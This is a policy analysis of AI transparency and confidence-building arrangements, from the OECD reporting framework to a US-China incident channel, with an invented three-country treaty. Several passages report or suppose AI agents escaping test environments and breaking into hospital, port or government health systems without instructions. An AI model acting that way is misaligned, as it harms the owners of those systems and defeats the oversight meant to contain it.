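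Of the 16 measures, the contact points and the regular meetings have the clearest record, and both specify exactly what a state has to do and how often. They require very little, but anyone in the working group can see whether a state has named a contact or sent an expert. Pleil found that the vaguer measure on sharing "national views" on cyber threats was less widely implemented, and it is much harder to judge whether a government has shared enough.

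## Who hosts AI transparency commitments today

The OSCE's cyber contact points depend on a small staff in Vienna who keep the directory, run the drills and arrange the meetings. No single body does this work for artificial intelligence. Under several AI transparency agreements, states or companies commit to disclosing specified facts about the AI systems they develop or use. Some of these agreements have a host institution that convenes the parties, keeps their texts, relays their messages and organizes the review. Others rely on a foreign ministry or a summit.

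### Company reports at the OECD

The most developed arrangement collects reports from companies and other organizations rather than from states. In 2023, under Japan's presidency, the G7 countries agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI as part of the Hiroshima AI Process. According to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024), the G7 asked the OECD, a Paris-based organization of mostly wealthy countries, to develop ways of monitoring how organizations apply the code.

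The OECD tested a questionnaire with 20 organizations in 10 countries, as reported in CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*. It launched the full version on 7 February 2025, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. Both developers of AI systems and organizations that only use or supply them can report. The OECD publishes the answers in full and names the organization that sent them.

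The answers are mostly descriptive. According to an observatory at the Mexican university UDLAP, organizations describe their practices, methods and governance in narrative form, for the institution as a whole and not for each system. A reader can learn how a company says it tests its models, but not necessarily how a particular model performed. An OSCE state's annual return, by contrast, gives figures for named units, which an inspector can check against what is in the depot.

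Nineteen organizations submitted reports in the first round, according to the OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency*. The total had reached 24 by late 2025, according to UDLAP, so growth was slow. Not all of these organizations are leading developers. Zawya's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among those that reported, but also mentions advisory, research and educational institutions.

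The review is an analysis of the answers. The OECD published the first one in September 2025 and found that many organizations were developing increasingly sophisticated evaluation methods. Such analyses help show what is normal in the industry, but they are a weak check on any one company because they rely on what organizations write about themselves. CADE notes that being listed on the OECD's website is not an endorsement or certification.

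The OECD (2026) presented version 2.0 of the framework at its yearly ministerial meeting on 2 June 2026. Reports received by 1 September 2026 go into the next analysis. The new version is shorter and easier to fill in, mainly to attract small and medium-sized firms (OECD, 2026). That will probably raise the number of reports, but it will do less to show what the largest developers, who build the systems that worry governments most, are doing.

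Organizations are only "invited" to update their reports each year, so a company that reports once and then stops has broken no commitment. An OSCE state that misses its December deadline does receive a letter.

The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, is legally binding. Since August 2025, companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU have had to keep technical documentation, inform the firms that build on their models and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, its provider must also notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand the documents and, since August 2026, has been able to fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. These duties go much further than the OECD's questionnaire, but most of the information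 goes to the regulator rather than to the public or other governments. The Act also does not cover AI used only for military purposes.

### Promises about military AI

Governments have also made commitments on military AI, but with much less disclosure. The United States published the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and opened a revised text for endorsement that November. Nearly 60 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, not including China or Russia.

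An endorsing state agrees, among other things, to have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses of AI, to train the people who operate the systems, to test the systems throughout their working life, and to be able to switch off any that behave in unintended ways. It should also publish appropriate information about how it does this. Each government decides what is appropriate, since the text sets no format or deadline.

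The US State Department hosts the declaration, and the endorsing states held their first plenary in Maryland in March 2024. The declaration is not legally binding and creates no body to review how states apply it. Having a government as host is cheap and quick, but the arrangement then depends on that government's interest, which can change with an election. The host's rivals also find it harder to join.

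The summits on responsible AI in the military domain (REAIM) are meant to reach a wider group. The Netherlands hosted the first with South Korea in The Hague in 2023, South Korea hosted the second in Seoul in 2024, and Spain hosted the third in A Coruña in February 2026. China supported the call to action from The Hague but not the longer text from Seoul, which about 60 states endorsed. In A Coruña, only 35 of the 85 states attending endorsed the final text, and this time the United States was also among those that did not.

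The three texts differ, so the falling numbers may partly reflect more specific wording. But neither of the two countries with the most advanced AI has joined the latest one. The summits have no permanent secretariat and don't require participants to disclose anything about their systems.

### The United Nations panel and dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up two bodies for civilian AI, a scientific panel and a global dialogue. The panel has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and write a yearly report on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. The dialogue brings together governments and other interested groups. Its first meeting is planned for Geneva in July 2026 and its second for New York in 2027.

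The dialogue is open to all UN members, so it has by far the widest membership of any arrangement here, but it is also the least demanding. Neither the dialogue nor the panel requires states or companies to supply data. The panel works from existing research and may not prescribe policy, and the dialogue ends with a summary by its chairs. Neither mandate covers military AI, the area closest to the Forum's work.

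The UN has one advantage over the OSCE as a host, because the General Assembly can decide by vote. In February 2026 it appointed the panel's members even though the United States voted against. In the Forum, that one objection would have blocked the panel. But outvoting the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based, does not make those companies or their government share information.

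### The American-Chinese channel

The United States and China, the two states whose disclosures would matter most, have agreed to warn each other of serious AI incidents. The agreement took almost three years. Their leaders first discussed an emergency channel when they met near San Francisco in 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). When delegations met in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese side treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. That November, in Peru, the two governments agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

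The incoming Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks. The Los Angeles Times reported in May 2026 that the administration changed its mind after Anthropic, an American AI company, unveiled Mythos, a model with an alarming ability to break into computer systems.

In September 2026 the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for incidents. They did so in two separate statements, which ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side:

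| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for all AI, so the name is mostly a matter of taste. But an official deciding whether an event is reportable would want a single definition, and the two governments have published none. OSCE states also lacked shared definitions of cyber security terms, although in that case the Secretariat could at least collect their terms in one glossary.

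### Whether the November exchange took place

The dialogue started before the announcement. A Chinese commerce ministry spokesman said on 24 September that China and the United States had held their first AI dialogue during a round of trade talks there, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led it.

*中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("China-US AI dialogue begins"), a report in the Taiwanese newspaper UDN, gives 27 November as the date of the next round. Three days earlier, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("what the China-US AI dialogue should discuss next") still described the round as due that month. It is unclear whether the delegations met as planned.

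Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI on 19 November, when they met in Shenzhen during a summit of Pacific economies. This leaders' meeting was separate from the working round that Bessent and He were preparing. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

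This would be a significant commitment, but nobody has published its text. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, none of the written statements after the talks included it. In the Chinese account, reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should ensure AI "always remains under human control". That is compatible with Bessent's version but doesn't mention military decisions. If the two governments later disagree about what they promised, they will have only a television interview and a press summary to consult.

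### How an alert would work

Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release. Gilad Abiri's commentary in Caixin proposes that they also discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

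A week after the speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that no public statement had explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

Suppose an AI agent from an American company, working without instructions to do so, breaks into the network of a Chinese hospital and shuts it down. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* describe most of the steps that a warning would need:

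1. The company notices what has happened and tells the US government. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, points out that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring this.
2. American officials decide whether the incident is serious enough to report. The two governments would have to agree on a threshold. Triolo's example of a likely trigger is an agent that gains unauthorized access to computers in either country.
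3. Technical staff send the warning to their Chinese counterparts. Triolo thinks they could work in the existing AI safety institutes or in new regulatory bodies.
4. If the incident touches something like nuclear command systems, the warning should quickly reach both leaders, according to Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution.

The governments have not publicly settled any of these steps. The first is probably the hardest, because the company may not notice in time or may prefer to keep quiet. A government may know far less about what a private company's software is doing abroad than a defence ministry knows about the location of its own tanks.

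The channel also covers only the United States and China. VOA mentions that Australia found that an agent from the American company OpenAI had breached a government health data portal. Even if the channel had worked perfectly, it would not have carried a warning to Australia.

The AI dialogue's connection to the trade talks is another weakness. Days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on remote access to advanced chips, and China objected. If a trade quarrel stops the talks, the AI dialogue may stop too, much as the OSCE's budget dispute affected work that nobody opposed. The connection also has an advantage, because Bessent and He already meet regularly and have direct access to their presidents. A separate group of AI experts would be safer from trade disputes but might find it harder to get attention.

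Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship will allow for now, but he sees the dialogue as a possible confidence-building measure.

### What the OSCE has said about AI

The OSCE has said fairly little about military AI, though its media freedom representative has worked for several years on how AI affects freedom of expression. Military AI came up at the Annual Security Review Conference in June 2026. According to Vindobona's *OSCE Security Conference in Vienna Seeks New Approaches to Arms Control* (2026), a central theme was how drones, autonomous weapons and AI have changed warfare, and how poorly older agreements based on numbers of troops and heavy weapons address these changes.

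Secretary General Feridun Sinirlioğlu proposed five ways to modernize instruments such as the Vienna Document:

- Aim for sufficient defences instead of equal numbers, with transparency about offensive capabilities.
- Restrain destabilizing behaviour, such as military coercion, as well as troop numbers.
- Build a shared, up-to-date picture of the military situation instead of exchanging old data.
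- Update the emergency and reporting procedures for unexpected troop movements.
- Adapt inspections to the mobility and technology of modern armies.

As Vindobona summarizes them, none of the five proposals is specifically about AI. Transparency about offensive capabilities could include it, and so could the last proposal, but either would be hard to apply to software. An inspector who visits a drone unit can count the drones but will not see the code that determines whether they choose their own targets, and the unit can change that code the next day.

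The proposals were ideas for later, and the conference took no decision on them. The journal of the OSCE's *2026 Annual Security Review Conference* (2026) lists one substantive agenda item, on the security situation in the region, which took about four and a half hours over two days. AI had no separate item, though speakers may well have raised it under this one. Swiss Foreign Minister Ignazio Cassis, who chaired the OSCE that year, argued that the organization should prepare now for opportunities that may come after the war in Ukraine.

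Glod's interviewees were similarly cautious and generally thought that large changes to the OSCE's tools, or new tools, were unlikely in the present political climate. Using an existing procedure might therefore be more realistic. Glod's idea is to use the hazardous-incident procedure for drones, and extending it to military AI would be a small further step.

The procedure, which no state is known to have used, would need little rewriting to cover accidents involving AI. It already covers accidents whatever their cause, including a drone that crosses a border because its navigation software failed. But it would not cover an AI system that gives a headquarters bad advice with no visible effect abroad, or a civilian company's AI agent that breaks into a foreign network.

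### The arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Who takes part | What they disclose | Host | Review | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima reporting framework | Companies and other organizations, 24 by late 2025 | Descriptions of how they manage AI risks | OECD | Published analysis of the answers | Voluntary |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU | Technical documents, training data summary, serious incidents | European Commission | Regulator can investigate and fine | Legally binding |
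| Political Declaration on military AI | Nearly 60 states by the end of 2024, without China and Russia | Whatever information each state finds appropriate | US State Department | None laid down | Not legally binding |
| REAIM summits | States that attend, 35 of which endorsed the 2026 text | Nothing specified | A different country each time | None laid down | Not legally binding |
| UN panel and dialogue | All UN members; 40 experts on the panel | Nothing specified | United Nations | Yearly report on the science | No duty to disclose |
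| US-China dialogue and channel | Two states | Serious AI incidents, still undefined | None; the two governments run it through their trade talks | None announced | Political, with no published joint text |

Governments already have several places to meet and discuss AI, so bringing them together is the one function of a host that current arrangements perform reasonably well. None of these arrangements is known to provide a working message channel between governments. The United States and China have agreed to create one, and the EU's incident reports go only from companies to a regulator.

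Nobody reviews how states carry out their promises on AI either. The OECD analyses companies' answers, the UN panel assesses research, and the European Commission supervises providers. A government that endorsed the Political Declaration in 2023 and has done nothing since does not have to explain why to the other endorsing governments.

The OECD keeps a good public record of what companies have told it, going back to the first round. There is no equivalent record for states. Any disclosures they make about military AI are scattered across national websites in whatever form each ministry chose, so a foreign official who wanted to compare two armies' rules for testing AI would first have to find them.

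## What the Forum's design suggests for AI transparency agreements

Researchers have been proposing confidence measures for AI for several years, but few have looked closely at the Vienna Document. In *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, Miotto (2025) found only one earlier study that applied the document to military AI, and he considered that study "rather general".

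More of the literature starts from agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union. In *AI and International Stability* (Center for a New American Security, 2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre drew mainly on the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, which regulated how the two navies behaved when their ships met. They suggested similar rules for drones and other autonomous vehicles, because other countries can watch what a drone does even if they cannot read its code. Few people followed this up at first. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a later workshop on the idea, where one participant believed that people had spent more hours on such measures that day than on all earlier days combined.

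*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) reports on a workshop that OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley, held with AI companies, officials and academics. The participants listed measures including crisis hotlines, shared incident reports, joint testing and "system cards", which describe a model's intended uses, limits and test results. They left some hard questions open, including which events count as an incident and how to check a report without exposing trade secrets or users' data.

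The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026), a commentary on AI and nuclear weapons, uses the Vienna Document as a model. It proposes that while states negotiate a treaty, they voluntarily explain how they keep humans in control, give notice of exercises with autonomous systems, and agree on a procedure for AI incidents.

Miotto's version is the most detailed. He works at the OSCE's Conflict Prevention Centre and takes three chapters of the document in turn.

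| Chapter | What states already do | What they would add for military AI |
|---|---|---|
| II, defence planning | Exchange information on doctrine, budgets and procurement, with estimates of research spending where available | Spending and research on AI, weapons that use it, and doctrine for using them |
| III, risk reduction | Explain hazardous military incidents through a named contact point | Apply this to AI failures, and share the place, equipment and type of incident over the Communications Network |
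| IV, contacts | Demonstrate new types of major weapons to the other states | Show what AI does for the weapon, without revealing the software |

Miotto doesn't expect states to amend the Vienna Document soon, so the measures he proposes are voluntary. He wants states to discuss the results at the annual review or at a seminar where senior officers compare military doctrines. The seminar may be the better choice, because the annual review has hardly functioned since 2022.

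The main doubt about this approach is that AI is hard to observe. As an article in Lawfare puts it, lying is easier when a technology leaves little evidence of what a state is planning. Miotto largely accepts this. He thinks states are unlikely to let others inspect their AI software or to publish system cards, since both would reveal weaknesses to an adversary, so his measures concern the hardware. If a neighbour stations an AI-guided drone at the border, he argues, a government may care more about why it is there than about how well its software works. That is sensible for drones, but it does not help with large civilian AI models, which are not stationed at borders.

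### An invented agreement

*The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that major powers, above all the United States and China, should tell each other where their main AI data centres are and what their internal systems can do. In a modest version, Norland and Sudland, the imaginary neighbours from earlier, could sign an agreement with a third country, Midland. All three have companies that build advanced AI.

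| Subject | What each government promises |
|---|---|
| Training runs | 30 days' notice before anyone on its territory starts a run above 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, giving the developer, the dates, the site and the estimated total |
| Serious incidents | A warning within 48 hours if an AI system from its territory breaks into computers in another member country, or if someone steals a leading model |
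| Questions | An answer within 14 days, even if the answer is a refusal |

A small host institution keeps the text, runs the message channel and organizes a yearly review.

The threshold uses computation because developers can estimate it in advance. Suppose Aster, a company in Norland, plans to train a model on 100,000 chips for 90 days. Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and Aster expects to use 40 per cent of that capacity. Ninety days contain 7,776,000 seconds, so the total is

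100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ operations.

This is about three times the threshold. A Norland law requires Aster to tell the technology ministry, and the ministry sends a notice through the host. Sudland asks which safety tests Aster will run before release, and Norland answers within the two weeks.

Two months later, an Aster agent escapes from a test and gets into the computers of a port in Midland. (The European Leadership Network mentions a real case in which an OpenAI agent escaped a test environment and reached outside systems.) Norland sends Midland the time of the break-in, the addresses the agent used, the name of an engineer to call and an official statement that Norland's government did not order the break-in. Midland can now block the agent, but it still has to decide whether to believe the statement.

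Aster could avoid the first duty by stopping just below 10²⁶ operations and later resuming training of the same model as a "new" run, much as an army might split one exercise into two. The text should therefore count all of a model's training toward the threshold.

*Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures around Artificial Intelligence* (Romansky, 2025) distinguishes measures about capabilities, such as data exchanges, from measures about behaviour, such as hotlines. The training notices are about capabilities and the incident warnings about behaviour. The warnings are probably easier to agree on, since a government that wants to avoid an accidental conflict gains from sending one.

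### The decision rule

The three governments could decide everything by consensus, as the Forum does, or let two of them outvote the third. Voting is hardly realistic for new commitments, because Midland would probably not sign an agreement that let Norland and Sudland order it to disclose more. Consensus among three governments is also far less likely to fail by chance than consensus among the Forum's 57 states, but a lasting quarrel between two members could still block every decision.

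The Forum's experience suggests that the agreement should require consensus for commitments but not for holding meetings. The agreement could set a standing date for its review, which the Forum's review lacks, so that the review takes place unless all three governments agree to cancel it. It should also fix the agenda, because Russia stopped Forum meetings by refusing to approve theirs. Covering the past year's notices, incidents and unanswered questions would take a day. Each government could add one item that the others cannot remove.

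This arrangement keeps meetings going, but the commitments stay hard to change. The CNAS report describes the same problem in the regional security forum of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, where the consensus rule makes it hard to turn talks on contested issues into policy.

The most serious objection is that a government without a veto may leave, which would do more damage to a three-party AI agreement than to the Forum. If one state left the Forum, 56 would remain. If Midland had the largest AI companies and left, the other two governments would learn little from each other's notices. However, Midland would keep its veto over every new duty. It would lose only the power to stop the others from meeting, and it could skip a meeting it disliked without leaving the agreement.

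Some governments may refuse to sign even on these terms. If Midland refused, the other two should probably drop the fixed meeting, since Midland's notices would be more useful to them than a day of discussion.

### The review

A host can leave the review to discussion among officials, publish facts about who has reported, or let independent experts judge whether members have kept their promises. In the Forum, discussion worked for practical problems between willing governments, but it did not get states that had stopped reporting to resume. An expert panel with the power to judge would be hard to establish because large states have rarely accepted one in arms control.

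Publishing which governments have reported is a realistic compromise. The host would have a standing duty to publish, every April, the dates when each government's information was due and when it arrived, so nobody would have to approve each list. The Conflict Prevention Centre already compiles this kind of information for governments, but not for the public. Romansky draws a similar lesson from the EU's AI Act and recommends an oversight body for military AI that mainly handles information.

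The list should also include a quarterly report from each government, even if the government only writes "none", so that hiding a training run would require a false statement. Otherwise, as with military exercises, silence could mean either that a government had nothing to report or that it chose not to report it.

Publicity has often failed to influence governments that do not care about it. The US State Department has publicly named Uzbekistan for failing to report under the Vienna Document, and Uzbekistan had still sent nothing by the end of 2024. A government that sends an almost empty form on time would also look compliant on a list of dates. The host could record which required fields are blank, but it could not tell whether the other entries are true. Even this small task would require staff. Participants in the workshop described by Shoker and colleagues thought incident sharing would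 need a reliable third party with enough staff to handle the reports and maintain the database.

Still, such a list takes little effort and does not require anyone to disclose more than they have promised. It would help most with governments that are careless or short of staff.

### The channel

Norland could send its warning through an embassy, a hotline between leaders or a network that technical staff monitor all day. The Forum's Communications Network is a good model for such a network, because a government can send a message without anyone else's permission and everyone uses the same forms. But the 1999 rules set no priority for urgent messages and no deadline for answers. The host of a new network should add both, and test the contacts twice a year, as the OSCE's cyber staff do.

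*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* proposes a dedicated line between the two largest AI powers. They already have a leaders' hotline and a link between their defence ministries, but according to the paper, these lack the speed, expertise, protocols and resilience needed for AI incidents. If someone steals a leading model, for example, American officials need to reach Chinese counterparts who understand what the thieves can do with it.

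The OSCE's budget deadlock shows why members should protect the channel's funding, so that it stays usable when political relations break down. They could pay for three years in advance and let the old budget continue until they agree on a new one. A working group should also manage the technical manual and be able to make small changes by itself.

These measures fail if the other side doesn't answer. In February 2023, after a Chinese balloon had crossed the United States, China's military refused to take a hotline call from the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin. Shoker and colleagues report several explanations. Some researchers thought the Chinese military saw transparency as a disadvantage, while another said that Chinese officers try to avoid blame for mistakes. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* similarly predicts that psychology and organizational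 habits will shape the nuclear risks of AI more than the technology does. Regular drills might make answering feel routine for a junior official, and a written warning arrives even if nobody picks up the telephone, but neither can make a government reply if it has decided not to.

An open channel also benefits a member that breaks its promises, since it can read the others' notices while sending none. To address this, any of the three governments could stop sending training notices to a member that had stopped sending its own. Incident warnings would always go to everyone, because they are most useful between governments that distrust each other.

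Miotto suggests using the OSCE's network for reports on military AI incidents. This would save money, but the Forum took almost four years to open the network to cyber messages. China is not an OSCE state, so an agreement that includes it would need a different system.

### Legal status and expiry dates

An AI transparency agreement could be a treaty, a politically binding text or a set of voluntary measures. The Forum's experience supports a politically binding text, mainly because it avoids years of ratification and because Russia abandoned treaties as well as political commitments. The drawback is that it can be unclear which governments are still taking part. The text can reduce this uncertainty by asking governments to give 60 days' written notice, with reasons, before they stop reporting.

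Many governments would object to an agreement that is only politically binding. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Puscas, 2024), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, reports that a number of states in the UN talks on autonomous weapons insist that confidence measures must not replace a legally binding instrument. Pakistan holds that such measures make sense only against a background of binding rules. The United Kingdom replied that a binding instrument alone would not meet the need for confidence measures. Pakistan's point is strong where states want to ban or limit a weapon. It is weaker for a promise to send notices, because Norland gives up no capability by telling Sudland about a training run. For the same reason, Norland loses less if Sudland cheats than it would if both had agreed to limit their capabilities.

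The agreement still needs binding law inside each country, because a political promise by Norland's government does not oblige Aster to tell the ministry anything.

The threshold should have an expiry date. The Vienna Document's limit of 9,000 troops stayed in place while European armies shrank, and states did not agree on even a small remedy until 2012. A limit on computation would become outdated much faster. Suppose, as a made-up example, that better methods cut the computation needed for the same performance by two-thirds each year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ next year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ the year after, so the governments would no longer hear about models as capable as those that worried them when they signed.

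A simple expiry date would be dangerous, because a government that wanted to escape the duty could wait for the threshold to lapse and then refuse to renew it. The Forum had a similar problem with its five-yearly reissue, which had a deadline but no rule for what would happen if a state objected. It would be safer to set the replacement in advance. For example, the threshold could fall to a third of its old value every 12 months unless all three governments agree on another figure, so that refusing to negotiate would lead to a stricter rule.

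An automatic cut in the thresholds might be the wrong rule. If methods improve more slowly than expected, the host will receive many notices about unremarkable models. Governments with many developers may also resist an automatic cut from the start. *Article IV*, part of a draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It, would instead let a technical secretariat change the thresholds. Specialists could react faster and with better information, but they would also be deciding how much a major power must disclose, a decision OSCE states have never left to the Conflict Prevention Centre.

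### Where the comparison breaks down

Governments report on their own armies, but private companies build most of the leading AI models. According to Shoker and colleagues, policymakers who do not know what AI capabilities exist within their own borders may struggle to give other countries assurances. Romansky adds that companies' leading role makes it harder for outsiders to judge how advanced a state is. The accuracy of Norland's notice therefore depends on what Aster tells the ministry. Companies could report directly to the host, as they do to the OECD, but governments might not want a foreign rival to receive these reports without their approval.

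Outsiders can also see less of AI development than of military activity. A satellite can show a column of tanks or a data centre with 100,000 chips, but it cannot show whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) borrows a distinction from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that a state's declarations are both correct and complete. In the invented agreement, correctness would mean that Aster's run used the declared 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and completeness would mean that Norland had no undeclared run elsewhere. Completeness is harder to check, because an inspector who visits Aster learns nothing about a site that Norland has not declared.

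A troop report can help an enemy choose targets, as Russia said when defending its refusal. Information about AI can also help a rival build the same thing. The same study warns that even a few kilobytes of data from a verification device could leak an algorithm or some training data. CNAS notes that if one military explains how it tests its AI for safety, an adversary may copy the method and field more reliable weapons. That might still be preferable to its fielding unreliable ones, but governments will disagree about it. The invented agreement avoids most of this risk because states would report dates and totals rather than code, revealing less about what the model can do.

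An agreement with more members is also more likely to survive when one stops sharing information. After Russia stopped sending its data, most of the other OSCE states carried on because each still learned from the others. If only two governments exchange notices and one stops, the other has no reason to continue. A third member helps a little, but Shoker and colleagues point out that with three major powers, one might exploit crisis messages between the other two.

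### The case for a treaty with inspectors

Some researchers think that notices are far too weak. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that self-reporting needs checks because some parties may see a strategic benefit in cheating. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes much further, with a draft that would cap the size of training runs and have inspectors confirm that developers of the larger permitted runs use only approved techniques. A technical body could order a pause if monitoring revealed worrying behaviour. The *If Anyone Builds It* draft would ban runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the invented threshold. Developers would have to report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ in advance and hand over all the training code.

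If a single training run could cause a catastrophe, this position is hard to fault. Sudland would learn from a notice that Aster was about to start the run, but the notice would give it no way to stop Aster. The Forum's record supports this, since Russia answered or declined to answer questions about its troops in early 2022, and then invaded Ukraine.

The European record also suggests that inspectors would not be enough. Russia abandoned three treaties with thorough checks when it no longer wanted what they offered. An AI treaty would need governments that want restraint for their own reasons, and it would require access to training code, which companies guard most closely. Participants in Shoker's workshop were also wary of the popular comparison with the IAEA. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) concludes that it may be too early for AI arms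 control and instead proposes confidence measures on military AI research among the leading countries.

One approach could follow the other. *The Closing Window* presents information exchange as groundwork for later verification. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes special hardware in data centres that could confirm, for example, which safety tests a developer ran and when. Governments could use such checks informally at first and write them into an agreement later.

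European states took a similar path, but they needed 11 years to move from voluntary notices in 1975 to inspections in 1986. AI developers may not leave governments that much time. If governments want inspections eventually, they should fund the verification research now instead of waiting to see whether the notices work.

### The case for informal talks

Other proposals rely on direct talks between the United States and China. Unofficial talks are easy to start. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) and the Brookings Institution have held a dialogue on AI since October 2019, according to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). Participants can discuss awkward ideas without committing anyone, and some may later join their governments. CNAS points out that the talks' unofficial status also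 limits what they can achieve.

Official talks can also stay small. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* argues that the United States and China can sustain a dialogue if its scope is narrow, it meets regularly and both sides see some value in it. The two governments would develop shared definitions, exchange routine information, set up incident notification and review incidents afterwards. These tasks resemble the Forum's, on a much smaller scale.

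This is probably the best place for two governments to start. They need one agreed text, a fixed date for the next meeting and a shared record of the messages. Without these, the arrangement depends on the memory and goodwill of whichever officials are in office. The governments do not need an international secretariat to send each other a warning, and an outside host would add staff and costs and might add vetoes.

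Washington replaces many of those officials whenever the presidency changes hands. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies able to evaluate models, define thresholds and follow up, the leaders' support will produce "a channel rather than a process". The same would be true under a treaty or an organization like the OSCE. A host can forward Norland's warning within minutes, but Midland still needs officials who can understand it and are allowed to act on it.
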